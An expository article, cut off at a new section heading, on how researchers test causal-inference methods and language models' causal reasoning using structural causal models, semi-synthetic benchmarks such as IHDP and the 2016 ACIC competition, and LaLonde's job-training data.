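# Testing whether language models reason correctly about interventions in simulated worlds

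## Interventions, counterfactuals and why a simulator can supply the true answer

Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science that deals with the effects of actions, such as what a drug does to patients or what a school closure does to an epidemic. Anyone who recommends a policy is predicting, at least implicitly, what would happen with and without it. People now ask large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text, such questions, so it matters whether the models' predictions are accurate.

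Causal claims are hard to check against the world. A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it at the same moment, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. The same is true of a country that raises a tax. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Randomised trials partly solve it by comparing groups, but they are often impractical or unethical. Researchers who want to test a language model's causal reasoning therefore build small artificial worlds from equations, computer programs or full simulators, where they can compute both outcomes. They describe the world to the model or let it experiment there, ask what some action would do, and mark the reply against the computed answer.

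Much of the vocabulary for these tests comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. A single example, set in an invented hospital, is enough to introduce the terms.

### A hospital written as equations

Half of the hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Doctors give a treatment to most severe cases and few mild ones. In both groups, the treatment raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points.

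| Patients | Share treated | Recovery if untreated | Recovery if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (half) | 80% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Mild (half) | 20% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A **structural causal model** is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise covers whatever the model leaves out, such as the patient's genes or the doctor's habits. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the formal definition four parts: the background variables (the noise), the variables of interest, the functions that produce the second from the first and from each other, and a probability distribution over the background. For the hospital, draw three independent random numbers between 0 and 1 for every patient, and let

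- severity = severe if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise mild;
- treatment = yes if U₂ < 0.8 (severe patients) or U₂ < 0.2 (mild patients);
- recovery = yes if U₃ is below the recovery figure in the table for that severity and treatment.

Given the three numbers, nothing about the patient remains to chance.

The model's **causal graph** has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here the arrows run from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. The graph omits all the model's numbers. Because severity affects both treatment and recovery, it is a **confounder**, a common cause that makes their correlation differ from the effect of treatment on recovery.

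### Seeing and doing

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, includes questions such as how likely a patient is to have recovered, given that she received the treatment. The second, intervention, includes questions such as what share of patients would recover if the hospital treated everyone. The third, the **counterfactual** level, concerns a particular case that has already ended. For example, if a man had the mild form of the disease, went untreated and did not recover, would he have recovered with treatment?

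We can compute the association between treatment and recovery from ordinary records. Among treated patients, 80% are severe, so the recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. Among untreated patients, only 20% are severe, so the rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. The recovery rate is 20 percentage points lower among treated patients, even though treatment helps both severe and mild patients.

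An **intervention** sets a variable from outside the system. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). Here, do(treat) replaces the equation for treatment with the value "yes" and leaves the other equations and the noise unchanged. The treated group now contains equal numbers of severe and mild patients, so P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. Setting treatment to "no" gives 0.55. The difference, +0.10, is the **average treatment effect**, which is the mean outcome if everyone were treated minus the mean outcome if no one were.

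Confounding can also make a harmful treatment look good. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors prescribe a drug for a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did.

A statistician with good records can find the +0.10 without an experiment. The recipe is to take the recovery rate of treated patients within each severity group and weight it by that group's share of all patients, then do the same for the untreated:

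P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ P(recovery | treatment, severity) × P(severity), summed over the severity groups.

The effect is then **identifiable**, meaning that the causal graph and the available kind of data determine it uniquely. It would not be identifiable if the hospital had never recorded severity. A quarter of all patients were treated and recovered. Half were untreated, and anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered with treatment, so the recovery rate under do(treat) could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. By the same reasoning, the recovery rate without treatment lies between 0.35 and 0.85, and the effect between −0.60 and +0.40.

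Even with the severity column restored, the effect of treatment depends on the graph. If doctors measured severity after treatment, and the treatment itself made the disease severe in 80% of those who got it, against 20% of those who did not, the hospital's records would be exactly the same, but the effect of treatment would be −0.20. More records would not help us distinguish the two graphs because, as Pearl points out for a graph of this shape, a diagram that connects every pair of variables has no implications that such data could test.

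### What a perfect experiment leaves open

An ideal trial at the hospital would have unlimited patients, assignment by coin toss and no dropouts. Even if it found recovery rates among mild patients of exactly 0.8 without treatment and 0.9 with it, the question about the untreated man would still be open, because two quite different populations of 100 mild patients would produce those rates.

| Type of patient | Treatment harms nobody | Treatment harms as many as possible |
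|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 80 | 70 |
| Recovers only if treated | 10 | 20 |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Recovers in neither case | 10 | 0 |

In both populations, 80 of 100 patients would recover without treatment and 90 would recover with it. Of the 20 who would not recover untreated, treatment would save 10 in the first population and all 20 in the second. The trial therefore shows only that the chance that treatment would have saved the man is between 50% and 100%.

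Tian and Pearl (2013) derive such limits in general in *Probabilities of Causation*. If p₁ is the recovery rate with treatment and p₀ the rate without, then among untreated patients who did not recover, the share that treatment would have saved is at least (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀), or zero if that is negative, and at most min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/(1 − p₀). For the mild patients this is 0.1/0.2 to 0.2/0.2, or 50% to 100%. For the severe ones it is 0.1/0.7 to 0.4/0.7, or roughly 14% to 57%. The limits are sharp, meaning that they cannot be narrowed without a stronger assumption. One such assumption is that the treatment never harms anyone, which makes the answer for mild patients exactly 50%. The trial cannot confirm this assumption, since both columns of the table fit its results equally well.

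This gap matters in court. Pearl notes that civil courts ask whether it is more likely than not that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's action. If the man's family sued the hospital for withholding treatment, the lower limit would fall exactly on that threshold. If the treatment harms h out of every 100 mild patients, it would have prevented (10 + h)/20 of the deaths among those left untreated, so the family's case gets stronger the more people the drug hurts. The average effect stays at +0.10 whatever h is, so an adviser who knew only that figure could not help the court.

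Further knowledge can narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops this idea for cases where an analyst knows only part of the causal graph. In the hospital example, the trial and the records without the severity column show that treatment would have saved between 33% and 100% of the untreated patients who failed to recover, severe and mild together. Recording severity lowers the upper limit to 80%, but the exact share remains unknown. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, observe that no randomised experiment can measure the probability that someone would recover with treatment and also fail to recover without it. They add that special experimental designs can measure some other counterfactual quantities, such as the effect on the kind of patient who would have received the treatment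 anyway. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general theorem that answers at a lower level almost never determine those at a higher one.

### Running the same patient twice

Pearl objects that experiments cannot settle counterfactuals because nobody can take people who have already had a drug and rerun the trial on them without it. A simulator can do the equivalent by keeping the noise fixed and running again with a different treatment. Suppose the untreated man drew U₃ = 0.86. He did not recover, because 0.86 is above 0.8. If his treatment is changed to "yes" and his draw stays the same, he recovers, because 0.86 is below 0.9. A patient who drew 0.95 would have been ill either way. Untreated mild patients who fail to recover have draws spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. Half of those draws are below 0.9, so in this world exactly 50% of these patients would have recovered with treatment.

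*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) relies on the same property. It represents structural causal models as Python programs, so running a program answers any causal question about it. A language model taking such a test does not see the 0.86. It knows that the man did not recover, and has to infer from this what his noise could have been. This step is called abduction. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the question discloses the hidden number, it becomes an ordinary question about an intervention, however it is worded.

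However, the simulator's 50% is somewhat suspect because it depends on how the recovery equation uses the noise. If the rule for treated mild patients were "recovers if U₃ is at least 0.1", 90% of them would still recover and every possible trial would give the same results, but the share saved would be 100%. Running the program does not reveal which column of the earlier table is true of real patients, because whoever wrote the equation had already picked one, quite possibly without noticing.

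Keeping the noise the same across two runs is also harder than it looks. Simulators take their random numbers from a generator that turns a starting value, the seed, into a fixed sequence, and modellers commonly reuse the seed when they compare two policies. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows how this goes wrong in a model with two people, the first of whom may get a vaccine. Without the vaccine, the first number leads to person one's infection, the second sets that person's incubation time, and the third determines whether person two falls ill. With the vaccine, person one escapes infection and needs no incubation time, so the second number determines whether person two falls ill. Person two may therefore fall ill in only one of the runs, although nothing in the disease model connects the two people. Averages over many runs remain valid despite this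 error, but answers about individual cases do not. A test built on such a simulator could mark a correct counterfactual answer as wrong.

Buffalo and colleagues propose fixing this by tying each random number to a named event rather than to its position in the sequence of draws. The modeller then has to decide which events count as the same in both runs. Suppose a patient keeps an appointment but meets a different nurse. The random number used to determine infection could belong to the appointment or to the pairing of patient and nurse. If it belongs to the appointment, the two runs share their noise and the patient's outcomes can be compared. If it belongs to the pairing, the patient's infection has no valid counterfactual once the nurse changes. Buffalo and colleagues regard this choice as a modelling assumption that software cannot make for the modeller.

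Getting the counterfactual right matters even to someone who only wants to know how many infections a control measure prevents. When modellers simulate epidemics with and without the measure independently, the controlled epidemic can be larger by chance, so an effective measure can seem to do harm. In *Perfect Counterfactuals for Epidemic Simulations*, Kaminsky, Keegan and colleagues (2019) matched each controlled epidemic to exactly the same epidemic without the measure, which substantially narrowed the uncertainty and removed the nonsensical results.

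### What "known ground truth" guarantees

Researchers often describe these tests as having a known ground truth, meaning that the answer is right for the world of the test. A fully specified structural causal model determines every quantity at all three levels, so only a bug could make the calculated answer wrong. The test world need not resemble ours, and the hospital's equations would yield +0.10 even if no such drug existed.

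A simulator's answer can differ greatly from what would have happened in the real world. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* simulated how the COVID-19 epidemic might have gone in 2021 had people taken no precautions of their own, and found huge waves of infection. The simulation kept government restrictions at their actual strength and dates. Real governments tightened restrictions in response to the epidemic, so they would probably not have kept to the same timetable through much larger waves, and the paper itself urges great caution with the exact numbers. A language model that reproduced those numbers would have shown that it could follow the study's assumptions, but not that it could have advised a German minister. Mumssen, Eisenberg and Rodríguez (2026) describe a general problem with data that unfold over time: existing datasets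 either come from the real world and lack the counterfactual outcomes, or come from simulations too simple to capture complex causal dynamics.

### Three skills that tests often mix

A correct answer about the hospital could come from several abilities. If the question names a familiar drug, a model may recall the causal fact that the drug works. If the question supplies the table and the graph, the model can derive 0.65 and 0.55 from them without any medical knowledge. If it supplies only a spreadsheet of patients, the model must first infer which variable affects which. It can't do this from these three columns alone and needs other information, such as the dates of the measurements or the results of an experiment.

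Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes empirical knowledge from pure causal reasoning, and within the latter treats discovering a causal graph and calculating effects as separate skills. Astorga and colleagues illustrate a similar distinction with a thrown ball, where knowing the laws of motion is not enough to determine where the ball would have landed after a harder push.

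Tests that mix these skills produce scores that are hard to interpret. A model that remembers the drug can pass without calculating anything, and a model that could do the calculation may answer from memory and fail if the invented numbers make a well-known drug harmful. Questions can also be easier than they look. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated questions about interventions and counterfactuals at random from causal models and found that a simpler, lower-level calculation gave the right answer to 57.9% of them. This would happen in the hospital example if doctors assigned treatment by coin toss. Severity would no longer influence treatment, so a model could get the right answer of +0.10 by subtracting one observed recovery rate from the other, without understanding the difference between seeing and doing.

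Separating the skills also has a drawback, because real analysis uses them together. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) describes an analyst who has to read an account of a domain, work out the causal structure it implies, examine the data, decide whether the effect is identifiable, and then either estimate it or decline to answer. A model could do well on each step alone and still subtract 0.70 from 0.50 when a director gives it the hospital's raw records and asks whether to keep buying the drug.

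## How statisticians have tested methods for estimating causal effects

Statisticians were answering questions like the hospital director's long before anyone could ask a language model. They have developed dozens of methods for estimating effects like the +0.10 from records like the hospital's. Most of these methods assume that the records contain every confounder, an assumption called unconfoundedness or ignorability. The hospital's records satisfy it if they include severity. But with fifty possible confounders instead of one, and no formula for how they influence recovery, methods that share this assumption can give very different answers. To find out which methods to trust, researchers need data for which they already know the true effect.

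They have obtained such data in four ways, which differ in how much of the data is real. In the table, "covariates" are background facts about each person, such as age or severity.

| Design | Covariates | Who gets the treatment | Outcomes | Effects the researcher knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully simulated data | Invented | Invented | Invented | Every individual's |
| Semi-synthetic data | Real | Real or invented | Invented | Every individual's |
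| Generator fitted to real data | Real | Imitated | Imitated | Every simulated individual's |
| Real experiment as the standard | Real | Real, then made non-random | Real | Averages only |

### Inventing everything

The hospital's equations are a small example of a fully simulated test. The researcher uses them to generate patient records, then gives the records to each method being tested. A method that returns roughly +0.10 is right. Such data are very easy to produce, and the researcher can change one feature at a time, for example by making treatment rarer or hiding the severity column, to see what makes a method fail.

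The person who designs a test of causal inference methods has often also designed one of the methods. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2017) describes how this can bias a comparison even when everyone is honest. Inventors know how to tune their own method but run competing methods with default settings. They compare their method with only two or three others, often old ones, and may choose a measure of error on which it happens to do well. Inconclusive comparisons tend to stay unpublished. Simulated covariates also often follow a multivariate normal distribution, which is unlikely in real studies, where covariates are a mixture of counts, categories and measurements.

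Simulated data can accidentally reveal the answer that a method is supposed to infer. This happened in causal discovery, the task of recovering a causal graph from data. Suppose that X is noise with a variance of 1, Y is X plus independent noise of the same variance, and Z is Y plus another independent noise term of that variance. The variances of X, Y and Z are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers their causal order. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed that variance tends to rise along the causal order in commonly simulated random graphs. A simple baseline that used this pattern matched the strong results of some well-regarded algorithms. When the researchers rescaled all the variables to the same variance, those algorithms no longer recovered the graph.

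In real data, variance is not a reliable guide to what causes what, because it depends on the units. Recording a height in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million without changing its causes or effects. Rescaling the simulated data only partly solves the problem, since Reisach and colleagues found that the same simulations also leave a telltale pattern in the covariances. Written tests for language models can contain similar shortcuts.

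### Real children, invented outcomes

Semi-synthetic tests combine simulated outcomes with covariates from real people, which are correlated in messy ways. Jennifer Hill, a statistician at New York University, created the best-known one in 2011 using data from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised trial of an intervention for premature infants with low birth weight. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021) describes how the test is constructed.

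Hill began with the trial's records of each child's treatment and 25 covariates. She then removed the treated children whose mothers were not white, which left 747 children, 139 treated and 608 untreated. The two groups now differed systematically, as they would in an observational study, and some untreated children no longer had a treated counterpart. Finally, she replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones, so that each child's outcomes with and without treatment were both known.

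In the version that most researchers use, a child with covariates x has these expected outcomes:

- without treatment: exp((x + A)β)
- with treatment: xβ − ω

Here A is a fixed offset and β is a list of random weights, one per covariate. Each weight has a 60% chance of being zero and otherwise equals 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The constant ω is chosen so that the average effect on the treated children is exactly 4. A standard collection contains 100 such simulations, each with its own draw of the weights.

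Because both outcomes are known for every child, a researcher can mark a method on individual effects as well as on the average. The usual measure is the precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects (PEHE), which despite its name is an error, so lower is better:

PEHE = √[ (1/n) Σ (estimated effect − true effect)² ], summed over the n individuals.

Suppose there are only four children and two methods.

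| | True effect | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Child 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Child 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Child 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| PEHE | 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Method A gets the average effect right, but its errors for children 1 and 4 give it a PEHE of √(8/4), or 1.41. Method B is off by 1 for every child, which gives it a lower PEHE of 1. Method A would be more useful for deciding whether to fund the programme for all four children. A doctor with places for only two would prefer method B because it correctly ranks child 4 first.

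IHDP became the standard test for machine-learning methods that estimate how effects differ between people. On it, a neural network called TARNet and its relatives easily beat the causal forest, a method built from many decision trees that statisticians favour and have used in real studies. Curth and van der Schaar attributed this to a difference in what the methods estimate. TARNet predicts each child's outcome with and without treatment and subtracts one from the other, whereas the causal forest estimates the effect directly. Estimating the effect directly helps if the effect is simpler than the outcomes. In IHDP it is not, because one outcome is exponential and the other is linear, so their difference is as complicated as the exponential.

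Curth and van der Schaar then added the untreated outcome to the treated one, which made the effect a linear function, xβ − ω. The children, their covariates and their treatments stayed the same. Almost all the rankings reversed, and the causal forest now did best throughout. The original formulas were one of several set-ups that Hill used to compare methods. This set-up became widely used, but nobody had chosen it because it resembled child development.

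How researchers average the 100 simulations also matters, because a few extreme simulations largely determine the average. The standard deviation of the effect across children ranges from 0.04 in one simulation to 51.51 in another, so a method whose error is a tenth of that spread would score 0.004 in the first and 5.15 in the second. In the simulations where effects varied little, the forest-based methods did better than the neural networks even with the original formulas.

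### A competition with hidden formulas

The organisers of the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference tried to remove the advantage inventors have when they test their methods on their own data, by having different people create the data and the methods. They took 58 covariates for 4,802 cases from the Collaborative Perinatal Project, a large American study of pregnancies between 1959 and 1974, choosing variables that could plausibly appear in a study of birth weight and IQ. They then simulated the treatment and the outcome.

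The simulations had adjustable features, which Dorie and colleagues call knobs. These included how nonlinear the formulas were, what share of people received treatment, how far the treated and untreated groups overlapped, how many covariates influenced both treatment and outcome, and how much the effect varied between people. The organisers chose 77 of the 216 possible combinations and generated 100 data sets for each, or 7,700 in all. Entrants had to estimate the average effect of the treatment on the people who received it. They knew which features would vary and that the covariates included every confounder, but they did not know the formulas or the true effects. Some analysed 20 of the data sets by hand, and others submitted a program that the organisers ran on all 7,700.

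Four of the submitted programs were especially accurate. One was Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which predicts the outcome by adding up many small decision trees and then compares its predictions with and without treatment. The other three, SL+TMLE, calCause and h2o, each ran several prediction methods and either chose the best or took a weighted average. All four used a flexible model of the outcome. Programs that used flexible models only to predict who received the treatment did less well. Among the entrants who worked by hand, the two best entries modelled both the treatment and the outcome with boosted regression, although 20 data sets are too few for a firm ranking.

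Most programs in the competition estimated the effect accurately, with typical errors of about 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome or less, compared with a median true effect of 0.68. Their uncertainty estimates were much less accurate. A 95% interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but BART's did so about 82% of the time and SL+TMLE's about 83%. The h2o program's intervals averaged 6.1 standard deviations in length, too long to be useful. After the competition, the organisers combined BART with a correction step from SL+TMLE. The resulting intervals had nearly the right coverage but were about 50% longer.

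Dorie and colleagues also tried to predict when each method would do well. Features that a researcher could measure in her own data rarely explained more than 10% of the variation in a method's error. The team could recommend flexible outcome models in general, but could rarely say which method would suit a particular data set. The competition ranked methods mainly on an average effect, while Curth and van der Schaar looked at individual effects, where the shape of the effect matters more. This difference could explain why one change of formula was decisive in the reversal on IHDP, even though measurable features predicted little in the competition.

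The organisers made sure there was no hidden confounding, and told entrants so. Analysts working with real data have no such assurance, so the competition measured how well methods estimate causal effects when the hardest assumption, that there is no hidden confounding, holds.

Ten years later, two of the organisers helped reuse the data to test a language model. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave the original instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI coding model that newer ones have since overtaken, and had it write 20 programs. Three did not run, and five produced extreme errors, two of them above 100 billion standard deviations. In all five, the model had written a weighting method from scratch. Eight programs used an existing package for causal forests and came close to the accuracy of the middling human entries, though their intervals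 were too often wrong. None used BART, even though publications had recommended it for this kind of task for a decade.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the model because it compares 20 single attempts with entries that expert teams chose to submit, and the human h2o program also crashed frequently. But a user who asks a model once also gets a single attempt. Someone who tested only one of the 20 programs might have concluded that the model was nearly as good as an expert or that it was hopeless, depending on which one they tested.

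### Learning the formulas from real data

Invented formulas can affect which method performs best, so one remedy is to learn the formulas from real records. Neal, Huang and Raghupathi (2020) do this with neural networks in *RealCause*. They keep the real covariates and train one part of the network to simulate who gets the treatment and two others to simulate the outcomes of treated and untreated people. They can then generate each artificial person's outcome with and without treatment, so they know the true effect in the artificial population.

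RealCause also has adjustable settings. One moves each person's probability of treatment, p, towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, using p′ = βp + (1 − β) × (1 if p ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0). At β = 0.5, the hospital's severe patients would go from an 80% chance of treatment to 90%, and its mild patients from 20% to 10%. Comparable treated and untreated patients would become scarcer, which would make the treatment's effect harder to estimate.

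To check for realism, Neal and colleagues ran statistical tests for differences between real and generated records and generally found none. They acknowledge that the tests lose power when there are many variables. Even a perfect imitation of real records can have the wrong effect, because the records, like the hospital's, can fit two causal graphs with different effects. RealCause chooses between such graphs by assuming that the recorded covariates are the only confounders. This is true in the world it generates, but may not have been true in the world that supplied the data.

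In *Position*, a paper arguing for better synthetic experiments, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) tested how faithfully RealCause reproduces a known effect. They trained it on IHDP data with a true average effect of 4.02 and, like the original RealCause paper, found an error of 0.17. When they changed only the random seed, the error averaged 0.38 over 20 seeds and reached 1.77. With one seed and 100 different IHDP simulations, it averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. In one simulation with a true effect of −0.604, the error averaged 6.2 over 20 seeds.

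RealCause's answer key is still correct despite these errors, because it scores methods against the effect in the generated data, not the effect in the original. But the errors give us less reason to believe that a method which succeeds on the generated data would succeed on the original. Poinsot and colleagues also found that a method could rank best under one random seed and among the worst under another. This is a more serious problem, because a researcher who ran only one seed could not detect it.

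Other designers learn some parts of the simulator from data and set the rest by hand. In *ADCB*, Kinyanjui and Johansson (2021) fitted a simulator of Alzheimer's disease to the records of 870 patients. The records contained little information about treatment, so they took each drug's average effect from published randomised trials and assumed that it differed between two subtypes of the disease. For example, the trials might show an average benefit of 2 points on a cognitive test. If the subtypes are equally common and the designer chooses, without evidence from the trials, to make one subtype's benefit three times the other's, the two effects are 1 and 3 points.

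Johansson (2024), in *IncomeSCM*, simulated how studying affects later income. He fitted people's starting circumstances to American census data and wrote the rules for yearly changes himself, reasoning that next year's income is mostly close to this year's. Methods that predicted the observed incomes about equally well still differed greatly in how well they estimated the effect of studying. In *RealCause*, Neal and colleagues found encouraging evidence that predictive accuracy is a reasonable guide for choosing a causal method's settings. Johansson's result limits the usefulness of that finding, because an analyst can check a method's predictions against her data and find them accurate, yet still get a poor estimate of the effect.

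### LaLonde's job-training experiment

A real experiment avoids the need to invent outcomes. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used one, the National Supported Work demonstration, to test whether the nonexperimental methods of his day could have replaced it. The programme offered up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, including former addicts, former offenders, school dropouts and women on welfare. Because a lottery decided who took part, simply comparing those selected with those not selected gave a trustworthy estimate of the programme's effect. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that it raised earnings in 1978 by around $886 for men and $851 for women in LaLonde's samples.

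LaLonde then replaced the people who had lost the lottery with ordinary survey respondents. He used two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS), with 15,922 men, and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), with 2,490, as well as smaller groups drawn from them. He was then in the position of an analyst who knows who took a course but has no randomised comparison. The standard methods were supposed to adjust for the differences between the groups and arrive at roughly $886 and $851. Many instead produced estimates that the training had greatly reduced participants' earnings, and the estimates varied greatly with the details of the analysis. Checks of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the good ones. The survey men earned about $14,000 (CPS) or $19,000 (PSID) in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the men in the experiment, so the methods had a very large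 gap to adjust for.

In the late 1990s Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba recovered the men's data from old tapes and reached a much more favorable conclusion than LaLonde had. They used the propensity score, the probability that a person with given covariates is in the treated group. They came close to the experimental result by comparing participants only with survey respondents who had similar scores. But they had restricted the sample to men whose earnings in 1974 were known, which left 62% of LaLonde's treated men and raised the experimental effect to $1,794.

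Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd suspected that the choice of sample mattered, so they reran the analysis on three versions of the data. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) lists these as LaLonde's original sample, Dehejia and Wahba's sample, and a narrower one from an early phase of the experiment. In their own reanalysis, Imbens and Xu found that modern methods mostly give negative estimates of the effect for the men in LaLonde's original sample, and they note that Smith and Todd had reported a similar pattern.

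Imbens and Xu also applied about ten methods, old and new, to Dehejia and Wahba's sample, once with all the survey respondents and once after trimming the data to people who had close counterparts in the other group. Trimming changes who is in the sample, so the experimental effect changes too.

| Comparison group | Effect in the experiment | Raw difference in earnings | Estimates after adjustment |
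|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, everyone | $1,794 | −$8,497 | All positive, several close to the experiment |
| CPS, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,483 | Centred on the experiment |
| PSID, everyone | $1,794 | −$15,204 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| PSID, trimmed | $306 | −$1,505 | All negative |

After trimming, the methods largely agreed with one another. Their shared answer was right with the CPS but apparently wrong with the PSID, although the samples were too small to be sure. An analyst without the experimental results would have seen only the agreement and might well have found it reassuring.

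A placebo test can give some warning of bias. Training that began after 1975 cannot have changed what people earned in 1975, so its estimated effect on those earnings should be zero. Imbens and Xu found an effect near zero in the experiment but large negative effects with every non-experimental method, including on the CPS data, where the main estimates had looked good. The test is not conclusive, because it has to leave out the adjustment for 1975 earnings, which the main analysis includes. Still, Imbens and Xu conclude that success with the CPS data may have given researchers false confidence. They contrast this with a study of Massachusetts lottery winners that had six years of earlier earnings and passed its placebo test easily.

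Individual differences in the effect were even harder to recover than the average. In the experimental data, the estimated effect for different kinds of participant ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the untrimmed CPS group, the same method gave estimates from −$5,667 to $7,102, even though its average was nearly right.

LaLonde's design also has limits. Dorie and colleagues point out that each such study covers only one situation, and that a failure is ambiguous. A method may have missed the trial's figure of $886 because it calculated badly, or because the surveys lacked a confounder, such as motivation, that no method could have adjusted for. Success is also less informative than it appears. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a trial can show that estimates of how an effect varies between people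 are wrong, but cannot in general confirm that they are right. The estimates might be wrong only for people in a narrow band of age and income, and however large the trial, some band is so narrow that it probably contains no participants. Confirming the estimates requires a further assumption, such as that errors change smoothly from one kind of person to the next.

### Making an observational study out of a trial

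Researchers can avoid the ambiguity about missing confounders by starting from a trial and introducing the confounding themselves. Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2020), in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*, formalise a procedure that others had used sporadically. For each participant, a covariate sets the probability of treatment, and a random draw picks "treated" or "untreated". Researchers keep the record only if the draw matches what the participant received in the trial.

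Suppose that the hospital had run a trial with 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild patients, and had treated half of each group. For each patient, a researcher now draws "treated" with a probability of 80% if the case is severe and 20% if it is mild, and keeps the record only if the draw matches the treatment the patient actually received. On average this keeps 400 treated and 100 untreated severe patients, and 100 treated and 400 untreated mild ones. In the remaining 1,000 records, 50% of treated patients and 70% of untreated patients recovered, as in the hospital's misleading records. The full trial gives the correct effect of +0.10, so the researcher can check whether a method recovers it from the remaining records. If she deletes the severity column, she can measure each method's error when a confounder is hidden.

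Gentzel and colleagues prove that when the trial's two arms are equal in size, the procedure keeps half the records on average, however strong the confounding. The outcomes are real, and many trials are available. But the researcher still invents the rule for who gets treated, participants who drop out can make the trial's result an unreliable standard, and the effect on any individual remains unknown.

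They then compared seven methods on 37 data sets from four kinds of source: trials, simulators, computer systems such as databases, and semi-synthetic data, including some from the 2016 competition. On the computer systems, the researchers could run the same query under two settings and observe both outcomes. Most of the methods performed about equally well on the first three kinds of data, and clear differences appeared only on the semi-synthetic data.

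The competition's invented outcomes may have been more complicated than real ones, and so exaggerated the advantage of flexible methods like BART. Gentzel and colleagues lean towards this explanation and suggest that many modern methods are roughly equivalent on realistic tasks. But their own confounding was very simple, since it depended on a single covariate. They saw little change when they repeated the exercise with two, which partly addresses the concern, though doctors and job-seekers presumably weigh more than two factors. With more complex confounding, the methods might have performed differently from one another on the trial data as well.

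### The case for simulating anyway

Despite these problems, Poinsot and colleagues argue against giving up simulation and using only real experiments, chiefly because no real data set contains the answers to counterfactual questions, including the individual effects needed to calculate a PEHE. Simulation also lets researchers vary one condition while holding the others fixed, which LaLonde could not do with his surveys. Poinsot and colleagues attribute the problems to how researchers have used synthetic data.

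Poinsot and colleagues illustrate a better use with Causal Normalizing Flows, a neural-network method for answering counterfactual questions. The method assumes that every equation in the world is smooth and reversible. When they broke this assumption by distorting the noise in one simulated world, the method's errors hardly grew. They then trained it on two worlds that produce identical records but have different counterfactuals, much like the two versions of the hospital's recovery rule. The method's answers consistently matched the same world, so it made large errors whenever the other was the true one. A test that included only the world it matched would have given it an excellent score.

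To make such accidents visible, they propose that anyone who publishes a synthetic experiment should state five things:

- which causal models the test covers;
- which causal questions it asks;
- what data the methods receive;
- what algorithm generates the examples;
- how often each kind of example occurs as a result.

Researchers leave out the last item most often, and it can determine the result. An average over many simulated worlds favours methods that work in the most common worlds or, as with IHDP, in the most extreme ones. Anyone who builds a simulated test for an AI adviser has to make the same five choices.

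Poinsot and colleagues also want researchers to test methods where their assumptions fail, to start with simple worlds and add one complication at a time, and to report failures instead of a single average score. They want generators such as RealCause to pass tests on fully synthetic data before anyone uses them to rank other methods. Shared platforms could make this easier, but neither of the two open ones they examined, CauseMe and CausalBench, included counterfactual questions.

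With full disclosure, readers of the IHDP results would have seen that the outcome formulas suited neural networks, but a paediatrician still could not have known from it whether the original formulas or Curth and van der Schaar's altered ones were closer to her own patients. Poinsot and colleagues accept that a simulation can contain only what its designers thought to include, so they also call for more trials paired with observational records, from a wider range of fields. Most such trials now come from biology and social science.

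## Written questions whose answers are computed from a causal model

Written questions are the easiest simulated tests to produce for a language model. A program invents a small causal model like the hospital's, computes the answer to a question about it, and writes the question in English. The program can produce new questions on demand, so a language model should not be able to pass by memorising an old test. The best-known program of this kind is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 380 citations of CLadder and more than 20 other evaluations that use its questions.

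### How CLadder builds a question

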